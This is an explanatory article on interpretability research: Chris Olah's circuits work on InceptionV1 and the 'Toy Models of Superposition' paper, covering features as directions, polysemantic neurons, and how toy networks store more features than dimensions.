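# Features as Directions: Chris Olah's Circuits Work and "Toy Models of Superposition"

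## The 2020 claim that features are directions

Artificial neural networks learn tasks such as naming the object in a photograph by adjusting a very large set of numbers until their answers are right. Nobody has written down how the trained networks work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work this out from the numbers, and they need a unit to divide a network into. Chris Olah, whose teams did much of the field's early work, proposed the *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's head. He also proposed that each feature corresponds to a direction in a space with one axis for every neuron.

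In March 2020, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues) set out the idea that features are directions. All six authors worked at OpenAI at the time. In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues) used very small networks to show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Its sixteen authors list affiliations with Anthropic and Harvard, and only Olah also co-wrote *Zoom In*.

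### Neurons, layers and directions

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. In the networks discussed here, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. For a given input, a layer's activations form a list called the activation vector. An image network runs the same neurons at every position in the picture, so it produces one activation vector per position.

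Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to mosaics and one that responds to the absence of color. A colorful mosaic might produce the activation vector (4, 0), a gray photograph of a street (0, 3), and a black-and-white mosaic (4, 3). Each vector is a point on a graph with one axis per neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons. The weights (1, 0) use only the first neuron and give the direction of its axis, while the weights (0.8, 0.6) give a slanted direction. An activation vector's value along the slanted direction is the sum of each activation times its weight, which is 3.2 for the colorful mosaic, 1.8 for the street, and 5 for the black-and-white mosaic. The slanted direction responds most to black-and-white mosaics, although the layer has no neuron for them.

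The numbers are invented, but the two neurons are real. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) added the activations of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron in an image classifier, then searched by computer for an image that maximized the sum. The result was a black-and-white mosaic.

### Three speculative claims

The first claim of *Zoom In* is: "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions." The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which are sets of features and the weighted links between them. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. *Zoom In* also states in the first two claims that researchers can study features and circuits rigorously and understand them.

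A footnote defines a "direction" as a linear combination of neurons in a layer, as in the mosaic example. The glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any rule that assigns a single number to each image, so every neuron trivially computes a feature. The stronger claim is that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, computes a *meaningful* feature, which the glossary defines separately as one that genuinely responds to a property people can put into words. Many researchers doubted this in 2020. Some thought that image networks mostly detect texture, and others that the apparently interpretable neurons in the literature had been misread.

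Olah and colleagues called the claims deliberately speculative. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues also meant their claims both as empirical statements about what networks are like and as normative ones about how it is useful to think of them. A network with a few features that are not directions would count against the empirical claim, but it might still be useful to think of features as directions.

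### The curve detectors

Nearly all the evidence came from InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. It sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. According to Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits work, the network has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one at a time.

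The showpiece was a family of ten neurons in an early layer, mixed3b, which respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each prefers a different orientation. Nobody trained the network to find curves, and a skeptic could reasonably ask whether these neurons really detect curves or something that tends to accompany them. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments. Four concern how the neurons behave:

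- Feature visualization, which starts from noise and alters the image step by step to make a neuron fire harder, reliably ends in curves. Everything in the final picture is there because it raised the activation, so the link is causal.
- The ImageNet photographs that make a neuron fire strongly contain curves in its preferred orientation, and those that make it fire moderately contain flawed or tilted ones.
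- Artificial drawings of curves excite it near the expected orientation, whereas straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
- When one rotates a photograph, the neuron fades out and its neighbor in the family takes over.

The other three arguments rest on the network's weights. Each curve detector gets positive input from simpler curve detectors in the layer below, arranged along the arc of the curve, and negative input from those with the opposite orientation. The neurons that take input from the curve detectors detect circles, spirals and curved solids. For the seventh argument, the team set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following its own account of the algorithm. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) later showed in detail that the reconstructed neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

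This is a lot of evidence for ten neurons, but closer measurement left some questions open. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on one of the ten, 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve. But strong firing is very rare, and much of the weak firing came from images that Cammarata had labeled as having no curve. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. The team attributed the rest to noise and labeling mistakes, and found subtle curves in many of the images that Cammarata had labeled as having none. That is plausible, but it means using the neuron's activations to correct the human labels. The team also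 found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could change the neurons' activations by several standard deviations.

### Neurons with several unrelated meanings

Some neurons respond to more than one thing but still have one meaning. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, fires for dog heads whether they face left or right. The network detects the two orientations along separate, mirrored paths that inhibit each other, and then merges them.

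Neuron 4e:55, by contrast, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces separate images of whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron is not detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and regarded them as a major obstacle to their research program.

Polysemantic neurons make the weights between them hard to interpret. Suppose one neuron detects windows, another in the next layer detects cars, and the weight between them is large and positive. A reader can take this to mean that windows count as evidence for a car. Now suppose that each neuron has five unrelated meanings. The single weight between them then stands for 25 possible connections, one for each pairing of a meaning in the first neuron with a meaning in the second. The weight might be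 large because of one of these pairings and merely tolerable for the other 24, and a reader can't tell which from the weight alone. In a talk the same year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) described reverse engineering as understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. Polysemantic neurons block the first step, which the second depends on.

### Cars among the dog detectors

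The argument moved from neurons to directions because of a circuit for cars. In mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The weights into the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs, rather than sending it to another, perhaps more refined, car neuron. Later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

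A made-up layer of three neurons shows how the separation can work. The neurons detect terriers, hounds and spaniels, so a terrier produces (1, 0, 0), a hound (0, 1, 0) and a spaniel (0, 0, 1). A car produces a weak response in all three, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). A neuron in the next layer can detect cars by adding the three activations, subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU, which gives 0.8 for a car and 0 for any single dog. Another neuron can detect terriers by taking the first activation and subtracting half of each of the others, which gives 1 for a terrier and 0 for a car. The three neurons therefore represent four features. This method fails when features occur together. A terrier beside a car raises the car reading from 0.8 to 1.8, and a terrier beside a hound gives a car reading of 1 even though no car is present.

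In such a layer, a particular weighted combination of neurons represents cars, and that combination is a direction. No single neuron represents cars, so someone who inspects the neurons one by one will find three dog detectors that also respond to cars, but will never find the car feature. This is why the first claim describes features as directions. Olah and colleagues mostly found it helpful to talk about single neurons, which are directions too, but they needed the broader term for cases like this one.

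"Zoom In" named the phenomenon superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. This is possible because high-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. The network had a clean car neuron in mixed4c and mixed cars with dogs only afterward, so the mixture is hard to explain as a failure to tell them apart. For this reason, "Zoom In" called polysemantic neurons "in some sense, deliberate".

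The observation that some neurons were mixed is better supported than the inference that that layer had too few neurons, because nobody had counted its features. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives two possible causes of polysemantic neurons in image classifiers. A network may have more concepts to encode than neurons, or it may encode them along axes that do not line up with the neurons, which could happen even if it had enough neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty.

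### How far the evidence reached

The idea that meaning might lie in combinations of neurons predates 2020. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found no difference in interpretability between single high-level neurons and random combinations of them, and concluded that the space as a whole holds the information. *Feature Visualization* reported that random directions often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did. It also reported having "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and *Zoom In* did not supply a method either. The curve, dog-head and other detailed examples in *Zoom In* are single neurons. They are good evidence that some axes of the space are meaningful, but the same would be true if features were just neurons. Only the car circuit really bears on directions in general.

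*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) later helped on this point. InceptionV1's single-curve neurons miss some orientations, and some "double curve" neurons, which respond to two quite different orientations, partly fill the gaps. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers. These networks learn to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some of the learned directions were curve detectors for several of the missing orientations. One double-curve neuron broke down mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover double-curve detector, which shrank when Gorton strengthened the penalty that keeps the sums short. Gorton called the paper "a very early report" and offered examples, not a systematic survey.

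InceptionV1 was also a favorable case. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) chose it for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". Even there, Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers. He wondered whether there were also "hidden features" that nobody sees because they are always small parts of many neurons. Some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features. Single neurons are even less useful as units of analysis in language models. Most neurons in modern transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, are polysemantic, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026).

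Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, recur in several image networks, some of them trained on a different collection of photographs. They had not shown that whole circuits recur, and they warned that similar activations are not enough to show that two features are the same, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would often fire together. They thought circuits research could continue even if universality were false, though it might have to focus on a handful of important models.

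Superposition remained a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration of it in a neural network before their own. For that demonstration, they built networks so small that they could choose the features and count them.

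## Linearity and superposition as a joint hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues had to define what it means for a small network to store a feature before they could count how many it stored. They listed four properties, each stricter than the last: the activations break down into features, the features correspond to directions, the network has no more features than dimensions, and each direction is the axis of a single neuron. They expected the first two in most networks and the last two only in some.

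### Features that add up

A representation is *decomposable* if it consists of features that keep their meaning whatever values the other features take. A dog-head feature should mean a dog head whether or not the picture also contains a car. Otherwise a reader would have to learn the meaning of every combination separately, and twenty on-or-off features have more than a million combinations.

A representation is *linear* if every feature also has a direction. If W₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is its strength in a given input, and so on for the others, then the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. In the made-up layer of dog detectors, the terrier direction was (1, 0, 0) and the car direction was (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), so a picture where the terrier feature has strength 2 and the car feature has strength 1 produces (2.6, 0.6, 0.6).

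The word "linear" applies only to this step from strengths to activations. Elhage and colleagues thought the features themselves were almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, no weighted sum of pixel values can reliably detect a terrier in a photograph, and a network needs several layers to do it. Under the hypothesis, the network then represents the result by adding a multiple of one direction to the activations.

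The idea is older than the Circuits work. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) credits it to Mikolov and colleagues (2013), a 2016 paper by Arora and colleagues on word senses, and "Zoom In". Mikolov's team studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. They found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". We would expect this if "king" were roughly the sum of a royalty direction and a male direction. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tried the same sum on a transformer's embeddings. "Queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens (words or pieces of words), but not first, even though Guha excluded tokens containing "king", "woman" or "women". That is far better than chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but the addition is only approximate.

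In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah criticized the 2022 definition for conflating the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linearity here means that features' vectors add up when the features occur together, and that a feature's vector grows longer as the feature gets stronger. Olah considered this the deeper claim. If some features needed several dimensions, researchers could adapt most interpretability work, but if features did not add up, researchers would have to rethink even how to read the weights.

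### What counts as a feature

Whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions but were not sure of any of them.

- **Any function of the input.** This is close to the glossary of "Zoom In". It makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", although the former looks like a mixture of two features.
- **Any property that humans can understand.** This excludes properties that people have not yet grasped, such as a chemical structure that AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, might use before chemists know about it.
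- **Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.** Curve detectors qualify, because they turn up in many vision models above some minimum size.

Elhage and colleagues wrote the paper with the third definition in mind, though they admitted that it is "slightly circular". It explains what networks represent in terms of what larger networks represent. They also conceded that it is unhelpful for features that researchers observe only in superposition, though these are the features for which a definition matters most. To decide whether "cat face" is one of the features mixed in a polysemantic neuron, for example, someone would have to train larger networks until one had a cat-face neuron. They expected any given feature to get its own neuron in a large enough network, provided that features differ in importance, but they also expected that arbitrarily large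 networks could still keep many of their features in superposition.

### Why features might be linear

Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons to expect linear representations. The simplest is template matching. A neuron whose weights form a template fires more strongly the better the input matches, so its output already measures a feature's strength along one axis. Linearity also lets a neuron in the next layer pick out a feature in a single step, because that neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs. Finally, linearity can make learning more efficient, because the weights a network learns for "red" and for "circle" can work for red circles even if the training data contained none.

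These arguments are about efficiency and don't show that a network must represent features linearly. Elhage and colleagues gave a counterexample. Suppose a network has only one dimension in which to store two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1. It can round x down to the nearest third and use y to fill in the position within that third. This gives t = (⌊3x⌋ + y)/3, where ⌊3x⌋ is 3x rounded down. For x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, t is 0.4. Multiplying t by 3 gives 1.2, whose fractional part is y and whose whole part places x in the middle third. If the decoder guesses the midpoint of that third for x, the average squared error over many inputs is one ninth of the error when the network stores only x, or only the average of x and y.

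The code is more accurate than linear storage, but it is awkward to use. As t rises from 0.30 to 0.34, y falls from 0.9 to 0.02, and it drops similarly again at t = 2/3. The output of a single neuron in the next layer can only rise, fall or stay flat as t increases, so the neuron cannot recover y. Weights fitted to examples with x in the lowest third would also give wrong values of y in the other two thirds. The example therefore supports the arguments from access and efficiency.

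The nonlinear scheme also requires extra neurons. Networks cannot compute sudden jumps, so they would have to approximate them with steep ramps. Elhage and colleagues found that the scheme still outperformed linear storage with ramps 0.1 wide, but estimated that it would need 36 neurons for compression and decompression to do so. They thought it might be worthwhile only where a network has to carry information across many layers before using it. They also suspected that such codes would be hard to learn through training, and that superposition would do better in large models with many sparse features. They called this an intuition and listed the use of nonlinear representations among their open questions.

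The example also shows why the hypothesis is hard to refute. Someone could declare t a feature, and the representation would be linear again. Elhage and colleagues noted that one can redescribe nonlinear codes as linear ones with "more exotic features". Testing linearity therefore requires choosing the features before looking at the activations.

### Which directions a network uses

The formula for linearity does not specify which directions a network will use. In some layers, no axis is special. For example, if all the word embeddings in a language model were rotated and the next set of weights undid the rotation, the model would compute exactly the same thing, but every coordinate would mean something different. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate in such a layer to have a meaning.

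A layer that applies a ReLU to each neuron separately is different, because rotating the activations before the ReLU changes the result. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a *privileged basis* and usually reserve the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons during training, but does not guarantee it. The representation is *basis-aligned* if every feature's direction is the axis of one neuron, and partially basis-aligned if every direction uses only a few neurons.

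Axes can also be special for reasons other than the architecture. The 2022 paper gave the transformer's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, as an example without a privileged basis. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reported that its coordinates are special in practice. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each parameter. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains the reasoning with a thought experiment. If you rotate a network's parameter space, train the network, and then rotate the space back, plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

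### Room for more features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions has room for only m orthogonal directions. If features are directions and a network has more than m features, some must overlap. Elhage and colleagues argued that large language models do have more, because the models contain information about little-known people, and presumably about more such people than they have neurons. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a network might represent a minor politician as a combination of shared features, such as a country and a party, without a separate feature for that person.

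Overlap matters less in high dimensions because random directions are usually close to orthogonal. Cosine similarity measures overlap and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for orthogonal directions and −1 for opposite ones. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) construct directions by setting every coordinate at random to plus or minus the same number. In m dimensions, the cosine between two such directions is the average of m random signs, which is typically about 1/√m away from zero, or 0.032 in 1,000 dimensions.

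The number of almost-orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Garg and colleagues derive a formula that gives at least 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions with every pairwise cosine below 0.2, and more than 10⁴³ in 10,000 dimensions. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the Welch bound, which implies that any 100,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions must include a pair whose cosine has an absolute value of at least 0.031.

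Token embeddings are a case where vectors certainly outnumber dimensions. According to Guha, vocabularies typically contain 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, and embeddings have 768 to 8,192 dimensions. Among dozens of open models, Guha found one group in which most pairs of tokens are almost orthogonal and another in which the average pair is clearly similar. Even in the first group, the cosines look much as they did before training, when the embeddings were random. This is evidence that training preserves near-orthogonality, but not that it creates it.

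Interference depends on how many features are active at once. Suppose that every feature has a random unit direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and that the next layer reads a feature by projecting the activation vector onto the feature's direction. The result is the feature's strength plus an error from every other active feature, equal to the other feature's strength times the cosine between the two directions. This cosine is typically about 0.032 in size. If 10 other features are active at strength 1, their errors have random signs and partly cancel, so the total error is typically √10 × 0.032, or about 0.1. If 1,000 others are active, it is about 1, as large as the signal from a feature of strength 1.

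### Why exponential room is not exponential storage

Adding features to a network usually increases the number that are active at once. If each feature appears in 1% of inputs, a network with 1,000 features has about 10 active at a time, and one with 100,000 has about 1,000. In the example above, the first network could read its features with an error of about 0.1. The second could not read them at all, even though the space has room for far more than 100,000 almost-orthogonal directions.

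Elhage and colleagues made this precise with a result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. If the list has n entries and at most k are nonzero, reliable recovery requires a number of measurements, m, at least proportional to k log(n/k). Here the entries are features and the measurements are dimensions. If the density, the fraction of features active at once, is p, then k is about pn, so m must be at least proportional to n × p log(1/p). For a fixed density, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. Ignoring an unknown constant, the limit is about 22 features per dimension at a density of 1% and 145 at 0.1%.

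*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes the same trade-off as a competition between superposition and composition, the free combination of features. Four neurons that are either on or off have 16 possible patterns. A network can use them to represent four features that occur in any combination, or 16 items that never occur together. To represent four shapes in four colors, it could use eight neurons, one for each shape and each color, and another neuron could then easily respond to everything red. It could also use only four neurons by giving each colored shape its own pattern, but a weighted sum could then no longer pick out most of the shapes and colors. Sparse features fall in between because they do combine, but most combinations almost never occur.

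Compressed sensing algorithms can also search for the sparsest set of features that explains the measurements, which a neuron in the next layer cannot do. Garg and colleagues therefore split the hypothesis in two. *Linear representation* means that features add up to the activation vector, and *linear accessibility* means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover each feature. They proved that accessibility requires considerably more dimensions, and that adding a constant and an activation function such as the ReLU does not help much. Vompa (2026) then showed in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that fewer dimensions suffice if the readout may occasionally fail.

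| Method of reading | Must work for | Dimensions, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the sparsest explanation (compressed sensing) | every set of k active features | k log(n/k) |
| Weighted sums (Garg and colleagues) | every set of k active features | at least (k²/log k) × log(n/k); k² log n is enough |
| Weighted sums (Vompa) | any one set of k, with high probability | k log n is enough |

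The k² comes from the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. For the sum of k errors to stay within a given tolerance, each has to be smaller than the tolerance divided by k. Since cosines shrink only as 1/√m, m has to grow as k². When the signs are random, the sum typically grows only as √k, so m can grow in proportion to k. For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, with errors of up to 0.5 allowed, the construction by Garg and colleagues guarantees correct readings for any 6 active features, while Vompa's formula allows 65 with a 99% chance of success.

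Vompa considers the second situation typical of networks. That is reasonable if the directions are random, but a trained network's directions are not, and features that often occur together could interfere systematically. For a fixed number of active features, both results still allow the total number of features to grow exponentially with the dimension.

Garg and colleagues also found that the weights for reading one feature need to be almost orthogonal to the directions of the other features, but the feature directions don't need to be almost orthogonal to one another. For example, two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but the weights (1, −0.75) recover the first feature exactly and the weights (0, 1.25) recover the second. The feature directions do have to be almost orthogonal to one another when both they and the reading weights have lengths close to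 1.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, when features do not line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons each represent one feature, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45° gives roughly (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so rotating them back gives each feature its own neuron again. In superposition, features outnumber dimensions, so no rotation can give every feature its own neuron.

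A ReLU layer discourages such rotations, because it would set negative activations to zero. Its neurons can still be polysemantic for other reasons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network with four neurons that learns to multiply two numbers, x and y. The product is a quarter of the difference between (x + y)² and (x − y)², and the trained network computes something similar. Each neuron responds to both x and y, so it looks polysemantic if x and y are taken as the features, even though there are four neurons for only two features. One could equally say that x + y and x − y are the real features, which brings back the problem of defining a feature. The post still attributes a substantial share of polysemantic neurons to superposition.

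Elhage and colleagues also gave a formal criterion for superposition. If W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, a linear representation exhibits superposition when WᵀW, the matrix of dot products between those directions, is not invertible. This happens whenever one feature's direction is a weighted sum of the others, which is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions.

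Taken literally, the criterion is too easy to meet. With one neuron, two features and W = [1, 0], the neuron's activation equals the strength of the first feature and doesn't depend on the second. WᵀW has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so it is not invertible, and the model meets the criterion for superposition even though the neuron stores only one feature.

With W = [1, −1], by contrast, the neuron carries two features. Its activation is the first feature's strength minus the second's, so a positive value indicates the first feature and a negative value the second. Shi and colleagues analyze this case for independent features that are either on or off. A decoder with ReLUs errs only when both features are on, and at a density of 1% it misses about 1% of each feature's variance, while a purely linear decoder misses half at any density.

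Shi and colleagues separate the two cases by requiring that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover each feature to a chosen accuracy. Their definition excludes [1, 0], but it also counts two overlapping features in a plane as superposition, even though the plane has room for both without overlap. A simpler fix is to keep the original meaning of superposition and count only the features that the network stores. Elhage and colleagues did this in their experiments by measuring the length of each column of W, which is zero for a feature that the network ignores.

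## What the toy models found

### Invented features

Elhage and colleagues could count the features in their networks because they had defined the features themselves. Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress x into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstruct x from h. Its reconstruction is x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

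Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so h is a linear representation of x. To recover a feature, the network projects h onto the same direction, adds a constant bias from b, and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², averaged over many inputs. The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, included because some features help a real network more than others.

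The team also trained a linear model, the same network without the ReLU. In one experiment, the models had 5 dimensions for 20 features, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before it. The linear model always represented the five most important features, each in its own orthogonal direction, and left out the other fifteen. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. When features were active less often, it stored more than five. The extra features came in pairs with exactly opposite directions, and at first only the less important features shared a dimension this way. When features were active least often, all the stored features overlapped with others. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much the same.

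In the smallest version, the network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. It stored only two features when they were dense. At a density of 0.2, it stored four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 0.1, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

### Feature benefit and interference

The only difference between the two models is the ReLU, so the ReLU must make sharing worthwhile. Building on earlier work by Saxe and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues wrote the linear model's loss, up to constants, as

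L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first sum is the feature benefit. A feature adds its full importance to this part of the loss if the network doesn't represent it, and nothing if its direction has length 1. The second sum is the interference between features whose directions overlap.

Suppose a linear model has one dimension for two equally important features. If it stores only the first, with W = [1, 0], the loss is 1, from the missing feature. If it stores both, with W = [1, −1], the first sum falls to zero, but interference adds 2. Shrinking both weights can reduce the total to 1, which only matches the loss from storing one feature. In general, a linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

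Adding a ReLU at the output changes the result. Suppose only feature i is active, at strength 1. Its interference with feature j adds Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)² to the loss. For W = [1, −1] with no bias, the dot product is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the interference adds nothing. Positive interference still increases the loss, but a negative bias can remove it if it is small. For example, a bias of −0.1 removes a false signal of 0.1. It also lowers the true readings by 0.1, and the network compensates with longer weight vectors.

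Negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active at a time. If two interfering features are active together, they partly cancel, and the ReLU cannot restore what is lost. Sparsity makes this rare. With 20 independent features at a density of 1%, about 82% of inputs contain no active feature, 17% contain one, and fewer than 2% contain two or more.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves the advantage of sharing in a closely related model, which replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as t³ and drops the bias. Without overlap, the best network with d dimensions reduces the loss by an amount proportional to pd. With overlap and a cubic activation, the reduction can be proportional to pd³ when features are extremely sparse and numerous.

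### Two features in one dimension

The case of two features in one dimension is small enough to work out by hand, using the same kind of data as the toy network. Let both features have importance 1, and let each be active independently with probability p. When a feature is active, its strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

If the network shares the dimension between both features, with W = [1, −1] and no bias, then h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When at most one feature is active, both outputs are correct. When both are active, for example at 0.7 and 0.2, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two strengths. Both features are active with probability p², and the square of the smaller strength then averages 1/6. Since both outputs have this error, the expected loss is 2 × p²/6 = p²/3.

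If the network instead stores only the first feature, its best output for the second is the mean, p/2, which the bias can supply. The expected loss is then the second feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing is better when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 with sharing and 0.0308 with only one feature stored, about nine times as much. Sharing does better when p is small because its loss shrinks with p², the probability that both features are active, while the loss from ignoring a feature shrinks only with p.

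As p falls past 4/7, the better of these two solutions switches from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. The loss is continuous there, but its slope jumps because the two loss curves cross at an angle. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with ice turning into water.

"Toy Models of Superposition" maps when two features share a single dimension, fixing one feature's importance at 1 and varying the other's from 0.1 to 10, along with the density of both. Each point on the map averages ten trained networks, excluding the one with the highest loss. The map has three regions, in which the second feature is absent, shares the dimension, or has it to itself. The calculation above explains these regions. If the second feature has importance I, no greater than 1, the loss is (1 + I)p²/6 from sharing and I(p/3 − p²/4) from ignoring that feature. Sharing is therefore better when the density p is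 below 4I/(2 + 5I). When one feature is ten times as important as the other, they share the dimension only below a density of 0.16, and above it the more important feature has the dimension to itself.

These calculations compare only a few candidate solutions. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the loss exactly for the version without biases and found another, with both weights near 1/√2. Both features then push h in the same direction, and each output is the average of the two. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime and found that it occurs when features are dense and both matter. For two equally important features, its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as storing one feature and outputting the mean of the other. A network without biases cannot output that mean, so the confused solution has a lower loss than storing one feature.

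McGrath also found that the best weights shift smoothly within some parts of the map, which explains why one of its boundaries looks blurred. At p = 4/7, lengthening the shared weights from 1 to about 1.06 lowers the loss slightly, so the true crossing point is a little above 4/7. Shi and colleagues point out that the trained map shows where training ended up, which is not always the optimum.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

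More dimensions give features more ways to share them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many densities, then divided the number of dimensions by the number of stored features. The ratio stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of densities, rather than changing smoothly as they had expected, because the networks kept storing features in opposite pairs.

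To see what individual features were doing, the team defined a feature's *dimensionality*, its share of the available dimensions:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature orthogonal to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each direction has two neighbors at 72° (cosine 0.31) and two at 144° (cosine −0.81). The squared cosines sum to 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so the dimensionality is 1/2.5, or 2/5, as it should be when five features share two dimensions equally.

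The trained features clustered at a few such fractions, and each fraction matched a shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality | Cosines between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |

Another cluster, at 3/8, came from eight features at the corners of a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted. Many of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem of how electric charges that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. The toy network's problem is similar when it has to spread a fixed number of unit vectors to minimize interference. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) proved that the features' dimensionalities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions,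 so once the space is full, one feature can gain a larger share only if others lose some of theirs.

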